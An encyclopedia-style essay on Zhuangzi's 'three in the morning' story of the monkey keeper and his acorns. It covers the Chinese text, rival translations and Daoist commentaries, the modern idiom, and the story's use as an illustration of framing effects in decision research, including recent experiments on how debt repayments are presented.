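# "Three in the morning": Zhuangzi's monkeys and the framing of choices

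## The story and its place in the Zhuangzi

"Three in the morning" is a very short story in the *Zhuangzi*, a collection of Chinese philosophical writings from the fourth to the second century BC. A keeper is handing out acorns to his monkeys. In Burton Watson's translation, *The Complete Works of Zhuangzi* (2013), he tells them, "You get three in the morning and four at night." The monkeys are furious. When he offers them four in the morning and three at night instead, they are all delighted. Readers have long disagreed about whether the story's author is laughing at the monkeys or admiring the keeper. Decision researchers now cite it as an early example of a framing effect, a systematic change in preference caused by describing the same options differently.

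The Chinese text of the story is twenty-six characters long. The Chinese Text Project prints it beside James Legge's Victorian translation, under the title *The Adjustment of Controversies*. The keeper is a *ju gong* (狙公), or "monkey master", and the nuts are *xu* (芧), acorns. He first offers *zhao san er mu si* (朝三而莫四), "morning three and evening four", and the monkeys are all *nu* (怒), angry. He then reverses the numbers, and they are all *yue* (悅), pleased. We can call these offers the three-four schedule and the four-three schedule.

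The story leaves out much that readers tend to supply. The monkeys give no reason for their anger, and the keeper has no stated motive for either the first offer or giving way. The numerals have no unit. Legge writes "three (measures)", with brackets to mark the word as his addition. A modern retelling, *朝三暮四*, the brief for an animation contest, makes it three and four *sheng* (升), a measure of volume, and has the monkeys object that the morning meal is too small. Nothing in the original confirms this, though it is a natural guess. The Chinese also has no word for "each" or "every day". A. C. Graham, in *Chuang-Tzŭ* (1981), translates "Three every morning and four every evening", which makes the offer a standing ration, while Watson's version could describe a single day. The number seven, the total under both schedules, does not appear. Nobody eats anything in the story, and the monkeys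 are angry and then pleased only at what the keeper announces. The *Liezi*, another Daoist book, has its own version, which Koga Yoshie (1996), in *「朝三暮四」説話小考*, a short study of the tale, takes to be the later one.

### The book and its authorship

Historians know very little about Zhuang Zhou, the man whom tradition names as the author ("Zhuangzi" means "Master Zhuang"). Sima Qian, the court historian who wrote about him around 100 BC, says he came from a place called Meng, held a minor post in a "lacquer garden", and lived during the reigns of King Hui of Liang (370–319 BC) and King Xuan of Qi (319–301 BC). The book kept growing after him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Zhuangzi*, Guo Xiang, a scholar who died in AD 312, cut a collection of fifty-two chapters down to thirty-three, and his edition is the one that survives. Kogachi Ryūichi (2019), in *魏晉『莊子』注釋史における郭象の位置*,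 a study of the early commentaries, lists three other editions from the period, with twenty-six, twenty-seven and the full fifty-two chapters. Guo called the first seven the "inner chapters", and most scholars still credit these to Zhuang Zhou and the rest to later writers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this attribution as a hypothesis and cites Esther Klein's doubts about it. It also reports that when it was suggested that another thinker, Shen Dao, had written the second chapter, Graham wryly replied that we should think of whoever wrote it as Zhuangzi.

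The monkeys appear in that second chapter, the *Qiwulun* (齊物論), whose title is often translated "On Making All Things Equal". The Chinese can mean either a discourse on evening things out or, as Graham takes it, a sorting of things that evens them out. Legge's title, "Adjustment of Controversies", suggests that the chapter levels opinions more than objects. The chapter may not have survived intact. Wang Shumin, in *論莊子之齊物觀*, an essay on Zhuangzi's idea of equality, notes that the historian Ban Gu placed one of its sections among the outer chapters, and that a dialogue between the legendary emperors Yao and Shun interrupts an argument about knowledge. Both passages come after the monkey story.

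### Right and wrong between Confucians and Mohists

In the *Qiwulun*, Zhuangzi criticizes two schools by name, the Confucians and the Mohists. Confucius (551–479 BC) set out to restore the moral and cultural heritage of the declining Zhou dynasty. Late in the fifth century BC his first great rival, Mo Di, or Mozi, proposed a principle of universal love and asked whether each inherited rule and institution did people good or harm. Their followers quarreled throughout the age of the philosophers. In Zhuangzi's words, "What one calls right, the other calls wrong", and vice versa.

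The words for right and wrong here are *shi* (是) and *fei* (非). *Shi* is also the ordinary word for "this", and *fei* also means "is not", so Graham translates the pair as "That's it, that's not". He explains that in the formal debates of the period, a speaker used *shi* to affirm that an animal fitted the name "ox" and *fei* to deny it.

Zhuangzi bases an argument on the two meanings of *shi*, "this" and "right". Everything is "this" from its own position and "that" from another. Calling one thing "this" makes something else "that", and the labels switch when the speaker moves. If *shi* in the sense of "right" works the same way, then the Confucian's *shi* and the Mohist's *fei* are views from different positions, and there is little point in asking which side wins. The move from "this" to "right" is the weak step, because a Mohist could reply that two people may stand in different places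 and one of them may still be wrong about the ox.

A later argument in the chapter does not depend on wordplay. Suppose you and I argue and you win. Does winning make you right? We could call in a judge, but a judge who already agrees with you cannot settle the matter, nor can one who agrees with me, with both of us, or with neither. This is a good argument against arbitration, since we may have no judge whom we both have reason to accept, but it does not show that neither of us is right.

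Zhuangzi addresses the Mohist test of benefit and harm separately. A character in the chapter points out that a man who sleeps in a damp place wakes with a bad back but a loach does not, and that a man up a tree shakes with fright but a monkey does not. The character then asks which of the three knows the proper place to live. Zhuangzi himself proposes taking up a position he calls the hinge of the Way. The Way, or *dao*, is roughly the course that things follow of themselves. At the hinge, "this" and "that" are no longer opposed, and a person can respond to either without end.

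### The passage in order

The story comes at the end of a passage about oneness. Zhuangzi names a stalk and a pillar, and a leper and the famous beauty Xishi, and writes that the Way "makes them all into one" (道通為一). He adds that dividing things up completes something, and that completing something also damages it. A little further on, he gives the example of the musician Zhao Wen, with whom there is completion and injury only when he plays. Graham explains that any style of playing gives up some of what the music might have been.

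Only a far-sighted person understands this, and he does not insist on it. He gives up fixed categories and lodges things in the ordinary (寓諸庸, *yu zhu yong*). The next lines link *yong* (庸), the ordinary, to another *yong* (用), use, then to *tong* (通), getting through, and finally to *de* (得), success. In practice, the advice seems to be to work with the distinctions people already use, because they serve well enough, and to leave the metaphysics alone.

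The next two sentences have almost the same structure. Zhuangzi writes that to go along in this manner without knowing that it is so is the Way, and that to wear out one's mind making things one, without knowing that they are the same, is "three in the morning". There is something each person does not know, but the second is straining. On the usual translation, then, the phrase first appears as the name of a philosopher's mistake. This philosopher is an odd target, because he is labouring to prove that differences are unreal, which is nearly what Zhuangzi has just been saying himself.

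The chapter argues that asserting oneness adds to the number of things, which may explain why the labour is wasted. If all things are one and I say so, the one and my saying it make two. Those two and the original one make three, and from there "even the cleverest mathematician" cannot reach the end of the count.

The monkey story follows as an answer to the question of what "three in the morning" means. It matches the philosopher's case only loosely. Like the philosopher, the monkeys fail to see that two things are the same, since both schedules add up to seven, but they are not wearing themselves out over the unity of all things.

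A thirteen-character comment comes next, and later arguments depend on it: 名實未虧,而喜怒為用,亦因是也 (*ming shi wei kui, er xi nu wei yong, yi yin shi ye*). Word for word, it reads roughly "name and reality not yet harmed, and joy and anger become use; also *yin shi*". (The *shi* meaning "reality", 實, is a different word from the *shi* meaning "right".) Translators translate it differently. Paul Kjellberg's version, in his *Zhuangzi*, and Robert Eno's, in *Zhuangzi: The Inner Chapters* (2010), are useful alongside Watson's and Graham's.

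| Translator | Name and reality | Joy and anger | Last phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | "no change in the reality behind the words" | the monkeys "responded" with them | "Let them, if they want to" |
| Graham | nothing missing "either in name or in substance" | somebody put them "to use" | "the 'That's it' which goes by circumstance" |
| Kjellberg | "no loss in name or substance" | the keeper "made use of" them | "he went along with them" |
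| Eno | "no discrepancy between the words and the reality" | the exchange "stirred" them | so it is with assertions of "this is so" |

The Chinese has no subject for "become use", so a translator has to decide whose use it is, and the grammar allows two readings. In Watson's and Eno's translations, the feelings arise in the monkeys over nothing. In Kjellberg's, the keeper uses the feelings, and Graham's "his too" in the last phrase suggests the same reading, in which the keeper is the one who knows what he is doing.

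Watson's translation also differs from the Chinese over the word "name". Watson contrasts changing words with an unchanged reality, which is close to the modern idea of framing. In the Chinese, name and reality are both unharmed. The keeper's wording changes, so "name" can hardly mean his wording. It might mean the total he promises, or just the word "acorns", which still refers to the same thing. Either way, Watson's English makes the story seem closer to a framing effect than the original justifies.

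*Yin shi* (因是) means roughly "going by what is affirmed", and scholars dispute whether the monkeys or the keeper does so here. The phrase recurs in the chapter, including a few lines earlier, just before the definition of the Way. Watson translates it there as "He relies on this alone" and in the monkey story as "Let them, if they want to", so his readers could not guess that the Chinese phrase is the same. Graham translates it the same way in the monkey story and in the arguments about *shi* and *fei*, so readers of his English can see the link.

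In the closing sentence, the sage uses right and wrong to harmonise and rests in *tian jun* (天鈞), which Watson translates as "Heaven the Equalizer", Eno as the "balance of heaven", and Graham as heaven's potter's wheel. What the sage does is called *liang xing* (兩行), "walking two roads". Interpreters also disagree about which two roads these are, but in all three translations the sage keeps using the words "right" and "wrong" with other people. The sentence begins with "so" (是以), which implies that the sage resembles somebody in the story, though Zhuangzi does not say whom.

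### The idiom

The story survives in everyday speech as a four-character idiom, *zhaosan musi* (朝三暮四), "three in the morning, four in the evening". Koga gives the idiom two senses. It can mean the foolishness of people who, like the monkeys, are too absorbed in what is in front of them to notice that the result is the same, or it can mean deceiving people, as the keeper does. Koga also cites a scholar named Satō, who traces the two senses back to the ancient books. In his view, the *Zhuangzi* version satirises the monkeys' stupidity and the *Liezi* version satirises the keeper's trickery.

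In present-day Chinese, the idiom usually has a third meaning, fickleness. China Daily's language column *一课译词:朝三暮四* (2020) defines it as changing one's mind frequently and translates it as "chop and change". One of its examples describes a man who may be fickle about women but is entirely constant in his tastes in food and drink. The idiom can also apply to rules, and the writer Lu Xun used it in the 1920s to describe regulations that keep changing.

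This sense is hard to find in the story, where the keeper revises his offer once and the monkeys show no sign of wavering in their preference. The contest brief *朝三暮四*, which credits the idiom dictionary of Taiwan's Ministry of Education, explains the shift through the chapter's theme that people's views of things can switch back and forth as easily as three-four and four-three, with no fixed standard, so the idiom came to describe an unsettled mind. That may be right, or the four characters, heard without the story, may simply suggest someone who wants one thing in the morning and another at night.

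Koga thinks the idiom has done some damage to the study of the text. She argues that scholars come to the passage already sure of what "three in the morning" means, and so they read the exchange with the monkeys apart from the lines around it.

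## Daoist readings: foolish monkeys or a wise keeper

Most commentators think the story is about the monkeys, and that Zhuangzi is laughing at people who, like them, quarrel over differences that amount to the same thing. A minority think it is about the keeper, who shows how a sage gets along with people whose judgements he does not share. A reader can believe both, but the advice differs depending on whether we are meant to avoid the monkeys' mistake or follow the keeper's example.

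### The monkeys as quarrelling philosophers

The majority view is at least as old as Guo Xiang, who edited the book and wrote a commentary on it. In a remark on the story that Koga quotes, Guo writes that a person who understands oneness has no need to labour his spirit over it. If he does, we cannot rely on him, and he is no different from people who fail to see that things are one. He shares the confusion of the monkeys, who go by what they like and so think themselves right.

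Guo's comment explains why Zhuangzi might compare a believer in oneness to the monkeys. The believer has sided with oneness against difference, and has grown as attached to that side as the monkeys are to getting four in the morning.

Modern scholars usually think the story has a different target. Among those Koga quotes, Akatsuka says that people divide things that are really one into good and bad, and are in no position to laugh at monkeys. Fukunaga asks how different the folly of the world's learned gentlemen is from that of these shallow animals. Guan Feng applies the story to scholars who argue all day without seeing that everything is the same, and Wang Shumin compares the contending schools of the period to the three-four and four-three schedules. The Confucians and Mohists fit this description well.

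The monkeys do not fit the sentence that introduces the story, though, since they were not trying to "make one" (為一, *wei yi*) of anything. Chang (2017), in *On "Yin Shi"*, a thesis on the phrase *yin shi*, suggests that *wei yi* here means "working at one of them". The parallel comes from the *Shuoyuan*, a Han-dynasty collection of anecdotes, in which the emperor Yao has nine ministers and could not have done any one of their jobs himself. On this reading, Zhuangzi is describing someone who wears himself out for one side of a dispute without knowing that the two sides are the same, as the monkeys do. But Zhuangzi has used *wei yi* three times in the lines just before to mean that things are one, and he gives no sign that the meaning has changed.

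### The keeper as sage

Nakai Riken, a Japanese scholar of the Edo period, explained the story through the sage in the passage's closing sentence. Nakai writes that the sage rests in heaven's balance, where there is no "this" and "that" and no right and wrong. But the sage has to respond to the world, and since other people have their rights and wrongs, he sets up rights and wrongs too, to bring them into harmony. For Nakai, this is the point of "three in the morning" and the meaning of *yin shi*. Koga thinks Nakai was plainly correct and regrets that later scholars have paid him little attention.

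Her own argument begins from the story's position in the text. An author normally uses a fable to illustrate the text around it. This one follows a passage about the far-sighted person who leaves things in their ordinary places and precedes one about the sage who harmonises, so it fits there as a story about someone who keeps the peace, not as a joke about stupid monkeys.

In Koga's reading, the monkeys stand for ordinary people, who call three in the morning "wrong" and four "right". The keeper would have preferred to give three and then four, but he accepts their order and keeps the total at seven, which represents heaven's balance. She thinks it would have been foolish for him to lecture the monkeys about how the two schedules add up to the same amount, and just as foolish to try to win their goodwill by offering four and four.

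Identifying heaven's balance with the seven acorns is appealing because it gives the idea a role in the story, but it works better as an illustration than as a definition. The keeper could presumably have settled on eight acorns, and it is hard to see how heaven's balance could depend on how many he hands out.

Koga also argues that the introductory sentence, about labouring the spirit, is praise. She takes it to mean using the marvellous powers of the mind to bring about oneness, which only a sage can do. On this reading, those who "do not know that they are the same" are everyone else, and they do not need to know. She points to the sentence just before, where not knowing is part of the Way, which suggests that ignorance need not be harmful here either.

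This is the weakest part of her case. Her reading requires the sentence to change its subject halfway through, from the sage who labours to the people who do not know, and nothing in the Chinese marks the change. The verb *lao* (勞), to labour or tire out, is also seldom approving when its object is the spirit. Chang cites a phrase from Sima Qian's history that pairs it with tormenting the body. Elsewhere in the *Zhuangzi*, the philosopher scolds his friend Hui Shi, a logician, for wearing out his vital essence while he leans on a tree and drones.

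Even if the sentence is meant as criticism, the keeper can still be the sage. The target is then the straining philosopher, and the keeper is his opposite, a man who satisfies everyone without proving anything. Chang takes a similar view, in which the monkeys are stuck in one position and the keeper is free to move.

### Whose *yin shi*?

The better evidence is the phrase *yin shi*, "going by what is affirmed", in the comment that follows the story. Koga finds three interpretations of it among earlier scholars. Akatsuka, Kanaya and Mori think the monkeys are going by their own private *shi*, which is why they behave so stupidly. Fukunaga and the Qing-dynasty commentator Wang Xianqian read the phrase as advice to go by an absolute *shi* and so avoid such outbursts. Wang Shumin also takes the *shi* to be absolute, but thinks the sage goes by it. Koga himself thinks the keeper goes by the monkeys'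 *shi*.

Three other passages in the chapter use *yin shi*, and these readings can be tested against them. In the argument about "this" and "that", Zhuangzi says that going by *shi* brings with it going by *fei*, so the sage instead lights things up with heaven, and this too is *yin shi*. The phrase appears again after the advice to lodge things in the ordinary, and for the last time after the count of one, two and three, where Zhuangzi recommends not taking the first step at all.

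The private-bias reading fails this test because *yin shi* describes the sage or someone following Zhuangzi's advice in all three places, so it would have to be a good thing everywhere except in the monkey story. Reading it as an absolute standard fits the light of heaven better. But *shi* and *fei* change places in the same sentence, and a right that becomes a wrong when the speaker's position changes is not absolute. It would also be odd for Zhuangzi to rely on an absolute standard when he later argues that nobody can find a judge for a dispute.

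Going along with other people fits the advice about the ordinary very well. Lin Yunming, another Qing commentator whom Koga quotes, had already explained that advice as not using one's own *shi* and going by other people's. This reading fits least well after the count to three, where there is nobody to go along with. Zhuangzi may only mean there that we should leave things as we find them and stop counting.

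Graham explains *yin* through the formal debates of the period. A debater deciding whether to call someone a "black man" first had to choose whether to "go by" the black parts of him or the white. This kind of *shi* depends on a choice and changes with it. Graham contrasts it with *wei shi* (為是), a rigid judgement that the sage refuses to make, and attributes the flexible kind to the keeper.

In the line before the story, Graham's translation has *yin shi* "come to an end", and the Way begins only after that, so the keeper would be practising something that a sage eventually gives up. Graham reads the character *yi* (已) as the verb "stop", but Chang reports an objection from Scott Cook. The next chapter of the *Zhuangzi* uses the same construction in a warning about chasing limitless knowledge with a limited life, and there *yi* can hardly be anything but a particle that closes the sentence.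 Cook seems to be right. If the line doesn't say that *yin shi* stops, the keeper's practice can be part of the Way.

Chang's own solution rests on a different word, *yi* (亦), "also" or "too", which comes before *yin shi* both in the monkey story and in the sentence about the light of heaven. It often marks a likeness that the listener would not expect. In the first chapter, a quail fluttering about in the bushes boasts that this too is the height of flying. If the sage's judgement is *yin shi* "too", so are the judgements of the people he differs from. Chang concludes that every *shi* holds for some particular reason, including the sage's. The sage differs from the Confucians and Mohists only in knowing this and therefore being able to change. In the story, both the monkeys and the keeper go by a *shi*, but the monkeys think theirs is final.

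*Yin shi* may also not be a technical term, since the words can simply mean "because of this" or "likewise". Chang gives an example from the *Zhanguo ce*, a collection of political anecdotes, in which an adviser warns the king of Chu about creatures that wrongly think themselves safe. A boy is about to catch a dragonfly, a young nobleman is about to shoot a sparrow, and the adviser moves from each case to the next with *yin shi*. If Zhuangzi uses the phrase this way, we learn very little about the keeper from his comment. Chang replies that Zhuangzi pairs it with *yin fei*, "going by *fei*", where *shi* has to mean "right". The pairing settles the meaning in that sentence and makes the same meaning likely in the others.

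On balance, the phrase fits the keeper better than the monkeys. He is the only one in the story who changes his *shi*, and he does it because of theirs.

### Walking two roads

Cheng Xuanying, who wrote a further commentary in the early Tang dynasty, explains *liang xing*, "walking two roads", as being without right and wrong while not leaving right and wrong. The sage lives among people who argue, and may use their words, but their argument does not affect him. If the monkeys stand for the people arguing, the sage is their opposite and need not be anyone in the story. Akatsuka, who also blames the monkeys, takes *liang xing* to mean letting right and wrong both exist as they are.

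In Koga's reading, one road is right and wrong and the other is heaven's balance, and the keeper walks both when he changes the order of the portions but keeps the total the same. Cheng's gloss is similar and would also fit the keeper, but it describes a freedom of mind, which a hermit could have, while Koga describes a policy that she thinks Zhuangzi regarded as the proper attitude for a ruler.

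Graham takes the two roads to be the alternatives themselves, and translates the phrase as "Letting both alternatives proceed". He explains that in the formal debates, a decision to apply a name to one object "proceeded" (*xing*) to every object of the same kind. Zhuangzi keeps the right to switch to the other alternative and let that one proceed instead. In the monkey story, this means the keeper can work with either schedule.

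Brook Ziporyn, a more recent translator, also makes the keeper the one who adapts. In his version, quoted in Bradley's (2012) blog post *The Simple Way II*, the keeper "went along with the rightness of their present 'this'". The sage then rests in the middle of heaven's potter's wheel. Ziporyn points out that other writers, including those of the *Guanzi*, had used the potter's wheel to criticise the idea that right and wrong depend on one's perspective. Zhuangzi seems to accept that the wheel turns and to place the sage at the centre, where the turning does not matter. Kamamoto's (2022) thesis on wandering, *Zhuangzi's Concept of You 遊*, links the two roads to a heavenly and an earthly viewpoint. By drawing on both, a person gets beyond his own perspective and can take up others as they come.

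Graham's reading has the advantage that the story itself contains the two alternatives. But the most natural candidates for the two roads are harmonising and resting, the two things the sage does in the closing sentence. This favours Koga's reading and, in a different way, Cheng's.

### Respect or trickery

If the keeper is a sage, he gets what he wants by managing the feelings of animals that understand less than he does, and some of his defenders say so openly. Chang, among others, thinks the keeper uses the monkeys' feelings, and compares this to a line in the Confucian *Xunzi* about people making use of oxen and horses. Chang also says that the four-three schedule deceives the monkeys, who think they are getting more food. Koga says that as long as the keeper keeps the total at seven, it does not matter at all whether the monkeys understand.

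The version in the *Liezi* makes the charge much harder to answer. The keeper lives in the state of Song and loves his monkeys so much that he cuts his own family's food to feed them. When he runs short, he decides to limit the monkeys' rations, but he fears that they will stop obeying him. So he first tricks them (誑, *kuang*) by asking whether three in the morning and four at night would be enough. They jump up in anger. He asks whether four and three would be enough, and they lie down, delighted. The moral is that the sage uses his wisdom to "cage" (籠, *long*) the foolish crowd, just as the keeper used his to cage the monkeys.

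Koga cites Akatsuka's opinion that the *Liezi* version is a rationalised reworking of Zhuangzi's story. It supplies the motives that Zhuangzi left out, but it also changes what happens. In the *Liezi*, the keeper is cutting the monkeys' food. He offers the three-four schedule as a decoy, and when they reject it they feel that they have won and don't notice the cut. The terms *yin shi* and *liang xing* are gone, and so is any suggestion that the keeper is going along with anybody. The author may be satirising the keeper, as Satō thinks, but he calls the keeper a sage's equal, and a reader could take the story as practical advice.

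Liu Ji, a fourteenth-century statesman, gave the keeper a different ending in his book of fables, the *Yulizi*. Koga cites an article in which Satō traces this tale back to "three in the morning". A man in Chu lives off his monkeys. Every morning he sends them into the hills behind an old monkey to gather fruit, takes a tenth of it, and whips any that fail to hand over their share. One day a small monkey asks the others whether the keeper planted the fruit trees, and they say the trees grew by themselves. It asks whether they can pick the fruit without him, and they say anyone can. Then it asks why they work for him. That night, while he sleeps, they break down the fence, take his stores and leave for the forest for good, and the keeper starves. Liu adds that some rulers govern their people by tricks, without any proper principle, and that the tricks work only until somebody makes the people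 aware of them.

Zhuangzi's keeper "hands out" acorns and Liu's "levies" fruit, but the Chinese verb is the same, *fu* (賦). Liu's keeper gives the monkeys nothing they could not get for themselves, so Liu's tale is not a direct reply to Zhuangzi. But it does raise the question, which Zhuangzi's story does not, of why the keeper should be the one to decide that the monkeys get seven acorns a day.

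A critic of Zhuangzi's keeper can say that giving way on something he doesn't care about shows little respect. He lets the monkeys choose the order, which doesn't matter to him, but not the amount, which does. If he thinks they have misunderstood, he doesn't correct them because their mistake is convenient for him. Koga's remark about four and four somewhat supports the critic, since it means that the keeper is willing to listen only as long as he doesn't have to give the monkeys more food.

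A defender of the keeper can say that he tells the monkeys nothing false. He announces both numbers each time, and they get the schedule that pleased them. Insisting on his own order, or explaining at length why they ought not to care, would have put his judgement in place of theirs on a matter that affects them more than him. Many people in authority do not give way even when they lose nothing by it, though doing so may be only a small courtesy.

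One way to decide whether the keeper tricks the monkeys is to imagine Liu's small monkey explaining the offers to the others. In the *Liezi*, it would tell them that the keeper had cut their food and hidden the cut behind a false choice, and they would have good reason to be angry again. In Zhuangzi's story, it could tell them only that both offers add up to seven. They might still prefer the bigger breakfast, and the keeper would lose nothing by their knowing. The charge of trickery therefore holds against the keeper in the *Liezi* but, on the facts we have, not against Zhuangzi's.

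The charge of condescension is harder to answer, and the meaning of *yin shi* matters again. In Koga's reading, only the keeper sees the whole, and he manages monkeys who cannot. But if Chang is right that every *shi* holds only for some particular reason, the keeper's first offer was his own preference, no better justified than the monkeys', and he gave it up when he found that they minded more than he did.

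## Framing effects and the modern use of the story

Decision researchers leave out the commentators' themes of heaven's balance and the two roads and focus on the monkeys' change of mood. Both offers total seven acorns, but the monkeys react to them in opposite ways. This looks like a violation of description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of the same options should produce the same preference.

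### Description invariance

If two descriptions refer to the same option, anyone who prefers that option to an alternative under one description must also prefer it under the other, and anyone who finds it acceptable under one must find it equally acceptable under the other. To show that someone has violated this requirement, a researcher has to establish both that the descriptions refer to the same option and that the person's preference changes with the description. A change of preference alone is not enough, because people may value different options differently.

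The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, state the principle as "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". They count two descriptions as the same problem if the decision maker would see them that way on reflection, and her choice should then be the same even if she never reflects. An experimenter therefore cannot simply declare two options identical, because that depends on the chooser's considered view.

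Invariance is one of four main assumptions that Tversky and Kahneman identify in expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, in which a person weights the value of each outcome by its probability. They rank the four by how hard they are to reject. The weakest is cancellation, the rule that we should ignore any outcome that will be the same whatever we choose. Many theorists have given up cancellation, but nobody, they say, has given up invariance. Most theorists don't even list it as an axiom. A model that represents a gamble as a set of outcomes and probabilities can't record how the gamble was worded, so it assumes from the start that the wording makes no difference.

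### The disease problem

The best-known evidence that people's choices violate invariance comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs for fighting it.

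One group of 152 students read how many people each program might save. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. Of these students, 72 percent chose A, the safe program, and 28 percent chose B.

A second group of 155 read about the programs in terms of deaths. Under program C, 400 people would die. Under program D, there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain outcome, and 78 percent chose the gamble. If 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die, so C is the same as A, and D is the same as B. Tversky and Kahneman report the same reversal in several other groups, including university faculty and physicians.

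Their explanation relies on a reference point, the level against which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss. In the first version the reader starts from 600 deaths and counts the people saved as gains, while in the second she starts from no deaths and counts the deaths as losses. Each further gain or loss also matters less than the one before. The difference between winning $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between winning $110 and $120, and the same is true of losses.

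A small calculation shows how this can reverse a choice. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt size of a gain or loss is its square root, and ignore the theory's adjustments to probabilities. Saving 200 people is then worth about 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or about 8.2, so the safe program looks better. Losing 400 people feels like a loss of 20, while a two-thirds chance of losing 600 feels like a loss of only about 16.3, so the gamble looks better. The same curve makes people cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses, and the wording determines whether they see the outcomes as gains or losses.

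The effect also appears with more realistic choices. According to an article in Evonomics, people are more likely to spend a sum of money if they think of it as a bonus than as a rebate, which only makes up for an earlier loss. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment on lung cancer in which one group read how many patients survive surgery and radiation therapy, and another read how many die. The statistics were the same, but 18 percent preferred radiation in the survival version and 44 percent in the mortality version. The wording affected experienced physicians no less than patients.

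The disease problem's result has replicated well. In the Many Labs project, which repeated well-known psychology experiments in many laboratories, the effect was 0.60 standard deviations, roughly the difference between 36 percent of people making a choice and 64 percent making it. A later survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries gave almost the same figure. Across more than forty studies modelled on the problem, an average of 63 percent of people took the safe option when it was worded as a gain and 41 percent when it was worded as a loss. This gap is much smaller than the original one, and many people show no effect at all.

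Small changes to the wording can also remove the framing effect. When the safe program is described in full, as saving 200 people while 400 die, the difference between the two framings disappears. This is a problem for the view that gains and losses fully explain the effect, since some readers may be filling in what the short version leaves out. Some researchers doubt that such readers are being irrational.

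Other kinds of framing have a weaker record. There is decent evidence that people rate meat more highly as "75% lean" than as "25% fat", but whether a health message stresses the benefits of acting or the harms of not acting seems to matter very little. So we can't infer much about the monkeys from the success of the disease problem. Their two offers differ in how many acorns come in the morning and how many in the evening. Neither offer involves risk, and nobody describes one as a gain and the other as a loss.

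### Seven acorns a day

In *The Framing Effect of Cross-Period Temporal Choice in the Loss Domain*, an article in the Chinese journal *Acta Psychologica Sinica*, Ma, Li and He (2026) use the story of the monkeys to introduce the idea of invariance. They are psychologists in Hangzhou who study choices about time.

Ma and colleagues pair the story with a joke by the comedian Joe Wong, who once proposed to solve global warming quickly by switching thermometers from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Ice melts at 0° Celsius or 32° Fahrenheit, and nobody should think the smaller number means a lower temperature. They then present "seven acorns a day" (每天七个橡子) as a single ration with two frames, the three-four schedule and the four-three schedule. By the invariance principle, the monkeys should react the same way to both, but the first makes them angry and the second makes them happy.

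A temperature is plainly the same whether it is given in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but whether the two acorn schedules describe one option is open to dispute. Ma and colleagues have to supply both the total and the words "a day" themselves. They also leave out the comment about name and reality that follows the story, though it is the closest the original comes to claiming that nothing has changed.

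The article uses the monkeys only as an illustration. Its evidence comes from five experiments on debt, prompted by a problem in Chinese public finance. Local governments owed nearly 52 trillion yuan by mid-2025, and one official remedy is to swap old debts for new ones with lower interest and longer terms. Ma and colleagues wanted to know whether the description of the repayments affects people's willingness to accept a debt.

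In the first experiment, 1,200 people imagined owing 120,000 yuan and rated a repayment plan from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Some read that they would pay 12,000 yuan a year for ten years, and others read that they would pay 1,000 yuan a month for 120 months. Two other groups saw the same plans as graphs. In the second experiment, 403 people imagined buying a computer for 20,000 yuan in instalments over two years. Each person rated a yearly, a monthly and a weekly plan, three days apart.

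| Debt and presentation | Yearly | Monthly | Weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 yuan, in words | 5.00 | 4.35 | not tested |
| 120,000 yuan, as a graph | 5.23 | 4.95 | not tested |
| 20,000 yuan, in words | 5.30 | 4.93 | 4.08 |
| 20,000 yuan, as a graph | 5.38 | 5.13 | 4.65 |

People liked the plans better when the payments were fewer and larger. The effect was stronger when the plans were described in words than when they were shown in graphs, and in the second experiment the difference between the yearly and monthly graphs was small enough to be due to chance. The authors call the second design "harsher" because a person who sees every version can notice that they all amount to the same debt. The three-day gaps between versions made that less likely, but Zhuangzi's monkeys heard the second offer straight after the first.

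The shifts in the table are small compared with the monkeys' swing from fury to delight. People who gave the monthly plan 4.35 on average did not hate it. Even a small shift violates invariance if the plans really are one debt described twice, but a careful debtor might deny that they are, since the payments fall on different dates.

### Choosing between two debts

The other three experiments are closer to the policy question. People saw a graph of two ways to repay 100,000 yuan, a short plan with high interest and a long plan with low interest, and rated their preference from 1 (entirely for the short plan) to 7 (entirely for the long one). Among 900 people choosing between three years at 5 percent and seven years at 2 percent, the average was 4.31 when the graph showed monthly payments and 3.92 when it showed yearly ones. The average was 3.77 in a third version, which kept the monthly payments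 but compressed the early part of the time axis so that the short plan looked even shorter.

Two follow-up experiments, with 180 people in each, used plans of two and five years. Monthly payments drew people toward the short plan a little more than weekly payments did (an average of 4.59 against 4.88), although the weekly versions of both plans totaled over 1,000 yuan less. Compressing the axis had a larger effect, moving the average from 4.56 to 3.93. All these differences are modest, between about 0.15 and 0.32 standard deviations. But several move the average across the midpoint of the scale, from leaning toward the long plan to leaning toward the short one, and Ma and colleagues think that stronger compression might reverse people's choices outright.

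They explain the results by how long the repayments seem to last. Earlier research on time perception found that "one year" feels shorter than four consecutive periods of three months. Ten yearly payments should therefore feel like a shorter ordeal than 120 monthly ones, and people want an ordeal to be over. They also quote a Chinese saying that without debts the whole body feels light.

For choices between two plans, they add equate-to-differentiate, a theory Li has developed since the 1990s. It holds that people compare options one dimension at a time rather than working out a total value for each. They treat the smaller difference as zero and decide by the larger one. A graph that exaggerates the difference in length therefore makes people decide by length and choose the shorter plan.

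This may be right, but Ma and colleagues did not ask participants in any of the five experiments how long the repayments felt. They acknowledge that the mechanism still needs testing, and suggest measuring people's sense of time directly and tracking their eyes as they read the graphs. They also note that the debts were imaginary and tiny compared with those of a local government, and that in the choices between two plans, the instructions did not say how the interest was calculated.

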